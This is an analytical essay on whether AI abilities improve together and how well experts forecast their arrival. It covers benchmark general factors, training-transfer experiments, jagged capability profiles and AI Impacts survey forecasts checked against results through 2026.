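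Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because they think a rational user would start afresh with each job. This seems too strict. Participants thought they were dealing with one system, and doing well at one job is at least weak evidence that a system will do well at another. A carry-over of three points in ten is far below the bundler's near certainty, and it might be about right for some real systems. People who knew more about AI started with slightly higher expectations, but allowing for this knowledge barely changed the carry-over.

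The evidence on pessimism is more mixed. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid dropped from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five. But bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a separate questionnaire, failures on simple diagrams did lower people's expectations of how useful AI would be more than failures on complex ones.

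These results conflict less with those of Dreyfuss and Raux than they seem to. Everyone saw the same ten diagrams, so those who saw the tool fail on simple ones also saw it succeed on complex ones. Someone who expects the tool to find hard what people find hard would be alarmed by the failures and impressed by the successes. In the formula the manager used, these two effects cancel exactly when everyone takes the same test, because only the number of right answers then matters. Failures on easy tasks should lower people's opinion of an AI most when people see them alone, for instance in a screenshot shared because it is funny.

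How hard a task is for people is still an unreliable guide to how well newer models will do it. *Artificial Effort* (2026) examines the simple tasks that economists give people in experiments. Language models do well at addition but poorly at counting the zeros in an image, although economists consider addition more demanding. Projecting from people to models can also be right. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares 142 people with 46 language models on everyday questions about cause and effect, and the models tended to get the same questions wrong as the people did. These findings don't settle how closely abilities go together within AI systems, which depends on the models' own scores across many tests.

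The experiments on expectations described here all measured what lay users thought a system could do at the time. None tested when forecasters or AI researchers expected a new ability to arrive. Dreyfuss and Raux mention an experiment in which highly trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities, but those consultants were experts in business, not AI. Professional forecasters have more time and data than people answering an online survey, and may consider each ability separately. But Newell, Shaw and Simon expected too much of chess despite their expertise.

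## Do AI abilities in fact improve together?

Hundreds of language models have taken the same tests, so researchers can check how strongly their abilities correlate. They mostly use a method that psychologists developed for people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability contributed to all the scores. A general factor expresses this idea statistically, as one number for each test-taker that accounts for as much as possible of the variation in scores across many tests.

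### How researchers extract a general factor

The starting point is a table with a row for each model, a column for each benchmark and a score in each cell. The simplest method is then as follows:

1. Rescale each column so that its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of spread, is 1. A test on which scores run from 2% to 8% now counts as much as one on which they run from 20% to 80%.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. It is 1 if scores on the two tests rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 if they have no such relation.
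3. Give each benchmark a weight, and add up each model's weighted scores to get one total per model. Choose the weights that spread these totals out as much as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The totals are called the first component.
4. Divide the variance of the totals by the number of benchmarks, which is the variance of the whole table. This gives the share of the variation that the first component accounts for.

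*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied this method to 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition math, programming and graduate-level science. The totals had a variance of 4.5, so the first component accounted for 4.5 / 5, or 90%, of the variation. If the five tests had been unrelated, its share in a large sample would have been about 20%. The weights were nearly equal, so a model's total was close to a plain average of its rescaled scores.

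### How strong the general factor is

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and kept 591 that were reasonably distinct. Scores on twelve tests of reasoning, math, reading and knowledge had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, while in people it usually accounts for 40% to 50%.

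Part of this strength comes from the choice of tests. Nine of the twelve were sections of the same multiple-choice exam, and the three knowledge scores were almost interchangeable, with correlations of 0.98 or 0.99. None of the tests covered spatial ability, and Ilić and Gignac warn that this may have inflated the factor. Long tests also raise the correlations because they give more precise scores, and a machine can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than in people.

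Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation. They then gave ten models tests that psychologists use on people. Scores on one of these, which involves completing a grid of abstract shapes, had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With so few models this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the 75% depends on which abilities the standard benchmarks happen to cover.

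Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as math or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. A model's rank on a math test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another math test.

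Epoch AI's broader analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, used benchmarks that included video, computer games and operating a computer. Many scores were missing, so the group filled them in with estimates based on similar models. Here the first component accounted for only about half the variation in scores.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
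| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Wide range, from 2023 on | About half |

The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but the broadest set of tests gave the lowest figure. All four analyses still found a strong general factor, so the people in the trivia experiment who expected an AI's abilities to go together had some reason to.

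### What size and date explain

If researchers tested children aged five to fifteen, the older ones would do better at nearly everything, and shoe size would correlate with spelling. A sample of language models has the same problem because it mixes small and large models, and old and new ones.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is largely a stand-in for model size. In Kearns's statistical model, size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. Modeling the scores this way removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on the main components of the language models' other scores.

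Size is probably not the whole explanation. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the correlation between a model's general factor and its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) was 0.54, so it accounted for about 29% of the variation in the factor. But parameter count is a crude measure of scale, since developers can train a small model on far more text.

Krakauer tested the effect of release date by removing the upward trend from each benchmark's scores, leaving only how far each model was above or below the usual score at its release. The first component then accounted for 77% of the variation instead of 90%. Models that did unusually well on one benchmark for their time usually did so on the others too.

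If model size turns out to be the common cause, that may not matter much to a forecaster. Larger models would still be better at many things at once, even if nothing inside them resembled general intelligence. But the forecast would then depend on developers continuing to build larger models, and on the new ability improving with size.

### Is it getting weaker?

Krakauer also argues that the general factor peaked in 2023 and early 2024 and has since declined. He divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis in each, leaving out the science benchmark.

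| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

His explanation is that every lab at first followed the same recipe of larger networks and more text. Later, some labs trained models to reason at length before answering, while others specialized in code or tools.

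The fall to 64% is very weak evidence, because the last period has only four models. Krakauer checked what chance could produce by shuffling the scores within each benchmark, which destroys any real relation between the benchmarks. With seven models and four benchmarks, the shuffled scores gave a first component of at least 64% one time in twenty. With four models, chance would produce a result like this even more often. Krakauer accepts that he can't test the last period statistically.

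He has better evidence from the two middle periods, which have seven models each. With the science benchmark included, the share fell from 92% to 77%. These models came out within months of each other, so the general upward trend can't explain much of the difference. But fourteen models is a small sample, and the share can also fall when tests become too easy. Once most new models score above 90%, the remaining differences are largely noise, which doesn't correlate across tests.

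Krakauer goes further and suggests that abilities trade off against each other beneath the general factor, but the correlations he cites are close to what his method would produce by itself. After he subtracted the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. When the component weights the benchmarks nearly equally, subtracting it leaves the differences between each model's scores and that model's own average, which must roughly cancel out. With five benchmarks of similar spread, that forces the average correlation to about −0.25, whether or not being good at one thing makes a model worse at another.

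### One ability, two arrival dates

Even a perfect general factor would not make abilities arrive together. Suppose that the formula the manager used to predict an AI's success is true of a series of models:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

This year's model has an ability of 3. It solves a task of difficulty 1 about 88% of the time (1 / (1 + e^−2) ≈ 0.88) and a task of difficulty 6 only about 5% of the time (1 / (1 + e^3) ≈ 0.05). If ability grows by one unit a year, the results are as follows.

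| Year | Ability | Task of difficulty 1 | Task of difficulty 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 | 88% | 5% |
| 1 | 4 | 95% | 12% |
| 2 | 5 | 98% | 27% |
| 3 | 6 | 99% | 50% |
| 4 | 7 | 99.8% | 73% |
| 5 | 8 | 99.9% | 88% |

Models take five years to reach the success rate on the second task that they have now on the first, although one ability drives both. The models rank in the same order on both tasks, so the rank correlation is 1. A correlation shows only whether the models that do better on one task do better on the other. It ignores the average score on each task, so it doesn't show how hard either one is.

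Scores on real benchmarks have also risen at very different speeds. In Krakauer's data, scores on a general knowledge exam rose by about 9 percentage points a year and scores on competition math rose by about 34, even though the first component accounted for 90% of the variation.

To predict the second task from the first, a forecaster has to know how much harder it is and how fast ability is growing. Researchers can estimate difficulty only once models sometimes succeed. In this example, a model with an ability of 3 would solve a task of difficulty 12 about once in 8,000 attempts. It would normally score zero on a test of that task, as it would for a task of difficulty 20. A benchmark on which every model scores zero can't contribute to a general factor, because its scores don't vary. These tables don't include loading a dishwasher, so their high correlations give no direct evidence about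 it.

### One deep ability, or many that developers pay for

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so raising that ability makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for all that work at the same time, and the abilities rise together as a result.

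Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation, but the two give different forecasts for an ability that nobody is working on. It should improve anyway if the deep explanation is right, but if the contingent one is right, it will probably stay where it is until a company decides that it is worth paying for. Broad progress could still continue for a long time under the contingent explanation, but it would depend on continued funding.

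AI abilities have improved together in some systems but not in others. Early language models gained several abilities from a single course of training, while AlphaGo could only play Go.

The second component of Epoch AI's data is the largest pattern left after the first is accounted for. Models that ranked high on it were good at long computer tasks but relatively weak at vision and very advanced math. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced math as a result, as the contingent explanation predicts. But the component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI treats it as slight evidence.

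A better test would be to measure an ability that developers have never trained for and see whether it improves with the others. Outsiders can't easily do this, because companies don't disclose everything they train on. Researchers can instead train a model on one subject and check whether its performance on other subjects changes.

### What happens when researchers train one ability

Transfer is improvement on one kind of task that results from training on another. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) began with more than 20 publicly available models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that did well at math had not made similar gains on other kinds of tasks.

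These models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained the same model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, on math alone in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate worked solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it attempted the problems itself, and the training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers. These are the average scores on four tests of each kind.

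| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 28% | 50% | 54% |
| Other reasoning (science, coding, planning, medicine) | 30% | 45% | 51% |
| Other tasks (such as answering questions in conversation and following instructions) | 46% | 21% | 53% |

The two versions improved about equally at math, but the one trained by imitation got much worse at ordinary tasks, while the one trained by reinforcement learning got better. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's internal workings and choice of words far more than reinforcement learning did. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning sharpened the model's reasoning without disturbing what it already knew. As with Deep Blue, the system's other abilities depended on how it had acquired its skill.

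The middle row overstates how much both methods helped in general, because the planning test dominates it. The model's planning score rose from 11% to more than 65% with either method. On the other three tests, the average gain was about ten points after reinforcement learning but only one point after imitation, and coding got worse after imitation. So math training with reinforcement learning did help elsewhere, but much less than it helped with math.

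Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, tested transfer in every direction between four subjects. They trained a smaller version of Qwen with reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from one subject at a time. The logic problems involved working out who is lying. The table shows the improvement on each test in percentage points.

| Trained on | Math test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
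|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | +26 | +9 | +9 | +4 |
| Science | +21 | +27 | +4 | +2 |
| Logic | +24 | +13 | +77 | +3 |
| Puzzles | +18 | +19 | +13 | +27 |

Logic training improved the model's math almost as much as math training did, but math training barely improved its logic. Someone who saw the model improve in logic could reasonably have expected it to improve in math, but the reverse inference would have failed. A correlation between the two would not show this difference, because a correlation is the same in both directions.

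Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned a lot of math from its initial training text, so almost any practice at solving problems would bring it out. Logic and puzzles were probably rare in that text, so the model had to learn them directly. If this is right, much of what looks like transfer comes from an ability the model already had.

The gains in science may be smaller than they appear. The science test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model began at around 10%, presumably because it often failed to give a usable answer. It scored 20% after training on math and 22% after training on logic, both still below chance, so it may just have learned to finish its answers properly.

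Training on one subject could also lower performance in another. A model trained on science scored 38% on the science test, but after further training on math it scored only 25%. Teaching math first avoided this, and training on math, science and logic together gave good results in all three. A developer that wants a broad model therefore has a reason to train on many subjects at once, which would make scores in those subjects rise together even if training on one did little to improve the others.

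Experiments with AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, give equally mixed results. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports the least encouraging ones, from a test of longer training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. Doubling the training raised the gain at Sokoban from 36 to 68 points but helped little on other tasks. Success at online shopping rose from 34% to 37%, but it fell from 20% to 18% at household tasks in a text game and from 13% to 10% at simulated science experiments.

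*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) provides the best evidence of transfer. Its researchers trained a model to predict how a computer would respond to typed commands, and its score rose by 14 points. Without further training, the model also improved by 12 points at predicting the results of web searches, by 11.5 in software engineering and by 5 for calls to other software tools. The researchers think it learned general lessons, such as how one error leads to another. But most of the improvement appeared within the first ten steps of training, and the model had never practiced this kind of prediction, so some of the improvement may have come from learning what the task was.

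A general habit can also transfer without the subject knowledge. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), a model was trained to use a teacher's comments to correct its math. Afterward, it made better use of feedback on its code, but it was no better at solving coding problems on the first attempt.

These experiments are closer to Epoch AI's contingent world than to its alternative, at least for this stage of training, though they fit neither completely. Training one ability often improves others, so the abilities are not entirely separate. But the benefit is usually smaller than the direct gain, is stronger in some directions than others, and can stop while the trained ability continues to improve. The experiments provide much less evidence about the earlier stage, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. That stage gave chatbots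 several abilities at once, and researchers can rarely afford to repeat it with one subject left out.

### Why the profile stays jagged

An AI model is called jagged when its strengths and weaknesses are much more uneven than a person's. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, and his co-authors introduced the term, and Karpathy helped popularize it. Jaggedness can exist alongside a strong general factor. Suppose every model is excellent at math and poor at reading pictures. The models that are best at math may still be the best at reading pictures, in which case the two abilities will be highly correlated across models even though every model is jagged.

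Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, gives an example of uneven AI abilities in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025. A year before the talk, the best models answered about half the questions correctly on a test of PhD-level science, but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. She thought her three-year-old would probably be able to do the line task within a year, but would still be far from able to answer the science questions.

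Toner thinks such gaps may last, though many people expect them to close as AI improves. Her main reason is that some work is much easier to check than other work. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, which a math answer or a piece of code can provide almost immediately. It may take years to find out whether a business strategy was good. Arranging a summer of camps for several children isn't intellectually difficult, but its success is hard to score.

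She also points out that a model can use only the information that somebody gives it. A programmer can paste in a whole body of code, but most of what a colleague of hers needs to know to manage grants isn't written down. That includes how to deal with several clumsy university systems and out-of-date instructions, and whom to call when the official procedure doesn't work.

Other differences come from the setting. A scientist's AI assistant works among people who want it to succeed, while one that deals with the public or an enemy army will meet people trying to trick it. Many jobs that look purely mental also have a physical side. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds and repairs his own equipment, and she doubts that an AI without such experience could replace the older scientist who used to advise him. She adds that people who define general intelligence as the ability to do all mental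 work have already accepted a very jagged outcome, because their definition leaves out everything physical.

Toner argues that the order in which abilities arrive will matter, and that people who extend a trend to its end point tend to overlook that order. She doesn't conclude that progress will be slow or that any of these tasks is permanently out of reach.

She also describes the opposing view. If AI systems can take over AI research, they can find their own weaknesses and fix them one after another. The gaps would then close even in a contingent world, because the work each ability requires would take little effort. Another version is that companies will soon have "drop-in remote workers" that can do anything a person can do from a computer, so nobody will need to ask which parts of a job AI can do.

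The argument about research is the better of the two because it explains how the gaps would close instead of assuming that they will. It is most convincing where success is easy to measure. An automated researcher trying to improve an AI's business strategy would still have to find out which strategies worked, and one trying to improve a robot's hands would need the robot to handle real objects. It could invent better measures and simulations, so these are reasons to expect delays, not permanent limits. But the delays would differ from one ability to another, as Toner predicts.

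### What the best models still get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured some of the remaining gaps in November 2026. (The lead author, Oran Kelly, is not the Kelly of the trivia study.) The exam has 544 questions that people find easy, some in text and some with images. For example, test-takers must count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, or name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

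The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to be right consistently, over repeated attempts and close variations of a question, their average fell to 86%. Much of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. But the lower figure is more useful to someone who relies on every answer.

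Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This may be because a model that has misread a picture, for example by miscounting the objects in it, bases its further reasoning on that mistake.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gives similar evidence. It sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual tasks and traced 53% to misperceiving something in the picture. Another 41% came from failing to infer something the picture didn't show, such as a person's motive or what was behind an obstacle. Only 5% were errors of logic. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses across 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

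These tests exaggerate how jagged the models are in ordinary use, because researchers looked for questions where failure would be surprising. But Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar gap with standard psychological tests. People completed 81% of the grids correctly when they saw pictures of shapes, and about 44% when the researchers replaced the shapes with strings of symbols. The models did better with the symbols. In a game of searching boxes for hidden tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with only pictures, and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of the boxes.

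The profile may also be becoming less strange. Of the ten models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested, only the two strongest, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, tended to do worse on the same versions of the tasks as people did. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made significant progress on the exam in the six months before its release.

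That progress doesn't show whether vision is catching up because the models are better in general or because developers have been working on vision in particular. The next results may be even harder to interpret, because Google has published about a fifth of the questions and is running a contest for new ones that models get wrong. Developers can now use these questions to train their models on known weaknesses.

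## Did AI experts foresee the order in which abilities arrived?

Benchmark scores show which abilities improve together, but not when a machine will first fold a shirt or prove a theorem. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led three large surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, that asked AI researchers to forecast a separate date for each task. Enough of these forecasts can now be compared with what happened to check whether experts who consider abilities one at a time get the order right.

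### How the surveys worked

The first survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The second went to about 4,271 people, and 738 (17%) replied (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). The third covered five conferences and a journal and offered $50 for taking part. It received 2,778 replies, but the response rate was lower, at 15% (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

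The 2016 survey covered 32 tasks and the 2023 survey covered 39. Each respondent saw only a few, so each task received between 24 and 52 answers in 2016 and about 250 in 2023. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could manage it in less than a year, whether or not the lab would choose to.

The researchers calculated each forecast as follows:

1. Half the respondents name the years by which a task has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years, for example.
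2. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, which gives that person's probability for every future year.
3. They average everybody's curves.
4. The forecast is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

What people often call the median forecast is the year by which the respondents' average probability reaches 50%, not the middle respondent's answer. If one person gives a task a 90% chance by 2030 and another gives it 10%, the forecast is 2030, although neither thinks the chances are even.

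### Ten forecasts from 2016

| Task | Even odds by | What had happened by December 2026 | Criterion met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Pluribus, a poker program, beat professionals at six-player games in 2019 | Yes |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 2022 | Robots had folded clothes in demonstrations, but slowly | Apparently not |
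| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, using video of the screen | 2022 | DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, using data from the game | Only something like it |
| Write readable code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Language models could do this by about 2022 | Yes |
| Write a high school history essay that gets high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by about 2023 | Yes |
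| Do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | Aurora, a trucking company, began driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025 | Only something like it |
| Produce a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | An AI-generated song topped a chart of country music downloads in 2025 | Only something like it |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | 2034 | Programs beat the best players after millions of games | Apparently not |
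| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard math contest for undergraduates | 2050 | A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on a recent Putnam exam in 2025 | Yes |
| Routinely come up with and prove theorems fit for top journals, without help | 2059 | AI solved hundreds of long-standing problems in late 2026 | Yes for the proofs, less clearly for coming up with the theorems |

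Several of these verdicts are debatable. Plagiarism detectors in 2016 searched for copied text, which chatbots rarely produce, but software that looks for AI writing sometimes catches their output. The country chart counts only paid downloads, so a song can top it with a few thousand sales. Aurora's trucks drive fixed highway routes, while a truck driver also inspects the vehicle, secures the load and deals with the warehouse. The truck and song forecasts don't come due until 2027.

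The five abilities that have arrived, or mostly arrived, came in the order researchers predicted: poker, simple code, essays, the Putnam math competition and then research mathematics. But researchers were badly wrong about the gaps between them. They expected the Putnam to come 24 years after essays, but it came about two years after.

The experts were also wrong about where physical tasks belonged in the order. They expected laundry folding before any of the other tasks except poker, and they expected that by 2024 a robot would be able to assemble any LEGO set. AI doesn't seem to have met the criterion for either task, though it can now do mathematics that they expected in the 2050s.

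The researchers may have been ranking many of the tasks by how hard people find them. The earliest date in the survey, 2019, was for beating the best players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds, and the latest were for mathematics and for writing a bestseller. This looks like the human projection that Dreyfuss and Raux found in ordinary users. The forecast for the Go task is an exception that shows real expertise. According to the survey question, AlphaGo had probably practiced on a hundred million games, while the player it had just beaten had probably played 50,000. Researchers knew that machines learn slowly from experience, and gave the task a late date that still looks reasonable.

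### Mathematics came decades early

In 2016, researchers gave the two mathematics tasks the latest dates of all 32 tasks. In 2023, Grace and her co-authors added a harder one, in which the AI would have to solve a problem from a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. Researchers gave AI an even chance of doing this by 2050, the latest date for any of the 39 tasks.

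ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and forecasts for the 32 repeated tasks moved a year earlier on average. Grace and colleagues found that the typical forecast for writing a bestseller moved six years closer, while the one for proving publishable theorems barely changed. Researchers had evidently noticed that language models could write, but didn't conclude that the models would soon do original mathematics.

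Other forecasters took up the prize problems later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who regularly make forecasts about AI. Superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate predictions, answer the same questions. One of them, Dan Mayland, explains his figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. By June 2026, 17 people had answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) on the forecasting site Metaculus.

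| Forecasters | Date | What AI would have to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Solve a problem of this kind without further human input | 50% by 2050 |
| Expert panel | 2025 | Solve a prize problem or substantially assist | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Superforecasters | 2025 | The same | 21% by 2030 |
| Dan Mayland | 2025 | The same | 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | Solve a prize problem independently and have the proof published in a journal | 50% by December 2035 |

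The first solution came less than three months after the last of these forecasts. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the company's mathematicians directed about 10,000 agents working on the problem. The agents took no more than 88 hours, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

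On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organizations behind Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof the next day.

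The forecast from the researchers surveyed in 2023 was therefore about 24 years too late. The expert panel did better, but it still put the chance of this happening by 2030 at only one in five, and it happened within about a year. The panel's task was also easier, because it had seen two more years of progress and its question allowed AI to assist a person instead of working alone.

That difference matters for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work toward a simpler version of the problem, so the proof doesn't strictly satisfy the 2023 wording. He says in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* that Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps in parts of the subject where he was not yet an expert. The Navier-Stokes result comes closer to meeting the wording because the agents worked autonomously, although people chose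 the problem and directed them. But the survey asked what a top lab could do within a year if it tried, and it would be hard to argue that a lab able to produce both results was still decades from the milestone.

Strict criteria can also hide an ability that has arrived. Mayland put the chance of a yes to the panel's question by 2027 at only 2%, because he noticed that a problem would count as solved only once the Clay Institute recognized the solution. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. AI solved two of the problems in 2026, but because of the wait, he will almost certainly be right about 2027.

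Mathematicians were surprised too. In October OpenAI had announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he never thought he would see even that proved in his lifetime.

They think an explanation is missing. James Maynard, also at Oxford, was "super excited" about the Riemann proof but called it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and noted that nobody yet fully understands it. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University makes a similar point in Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*. Someone who works through an ordinary paper line by line should end up understanding why the result is true, whereas someone who relies on a computer's check learns only that it is true. This doesn't show that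 AI can't explain mathematics, because Alpöge published the code before anyone had made it readable, and people are now working on shorter versions. But choosing questions and making the answers understandable are large parts of a mathematician's job, and in these cases people chose the questions and are still waiting for answers they can understand.

A mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* compared the Navier-Stokes result to Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov. The comparison is useful for forecasters because the result did not arrive in the expected order. In the 2023 forecasts, researchers expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house by 2040, ten years before it solved a prize problem, but electricians still do this work. Anyone who had assumed that abilities would arrive in the forecast order, with a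 prize problem last, would have wrongly concluded in September that AI already had all the others.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Respondents to Grace's surveys also made one of two forecasts about AI as a whole. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do each one better and more cheaply than people.

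| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation, or nearly so. The surveys assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't come from asking different kinds of people.

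Grace and colleagues say they don't know why people answered the questions about tasks and occupations differently, but they suggest three possible reasons. People were told to assume that science would continue without a major disruption only in the question about tasks. They may have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks. For occupations, they may also have estimated when employers would actually replace all workers, although they were told to consider only what was feasible.

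The remaining suggestion, and the most relevant to bundling, is that respondents asked about occupations had just thought about particular obstacles, while those asked about tasks could simply imagine the arrival of human-level AI. Before giving a date for all occupations, the first group had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated.

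The 2016 results give this some support. The forecast date for automating the job of AI researcher ranged from about 2096 to 2140, depending on where respondents had studied. That was decades after 2061, the forecast for automating every task, including those of an AI researcher. The forecasts for truck drivers (2027) and surgeons (2053) came before 2061, so asking about occupations rather than tasks did not always produce a later date. Respondents may have known their own job well enough to see what would be hard to automate, or pride may have led them to overestimate its difficulty. When respondents in 2023 named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics.

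The 2023 dates contain a smaller version of the same inconsistency. Researchers expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2047, but to solve a famous open problem only by 2050. Different people answered the two questions, and the three-year gap could easily be noise. But the date for all tasks can't sensibly be earlier than the date for any one of them, and no one taking the survey had to check for this.

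Critics go further and say that such dates are guesses nobody should rely on. Some of their best evidence comes from the surveys. In 2023, people asked to name the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have an even chance of existing put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed dates put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues accept that effects like these are evidence against the forecasts' accuracy. The criticism is strong against any particular year but weaker against the order of the tasks, because a format that makes people give later dates will usually do so for most tasks at once.

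### How much the separate dates were worth

The best test of the order covers all 32 tasks in the 2016 survey, but only up to February 2023. Levermore (2023) judged that AI could do 10 of them by then, while the experts had expected about nine. He used only the answers from people who had named years, so his dates differ slightly from those in the table of ten tasks.

He scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't.

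| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The experts' dates | 0.21 |
| The same dates, but 1.5 times as far away | 0.27 |
| The same dates, but 1.5 times closer | 0.29 |
| The same dates, shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 |

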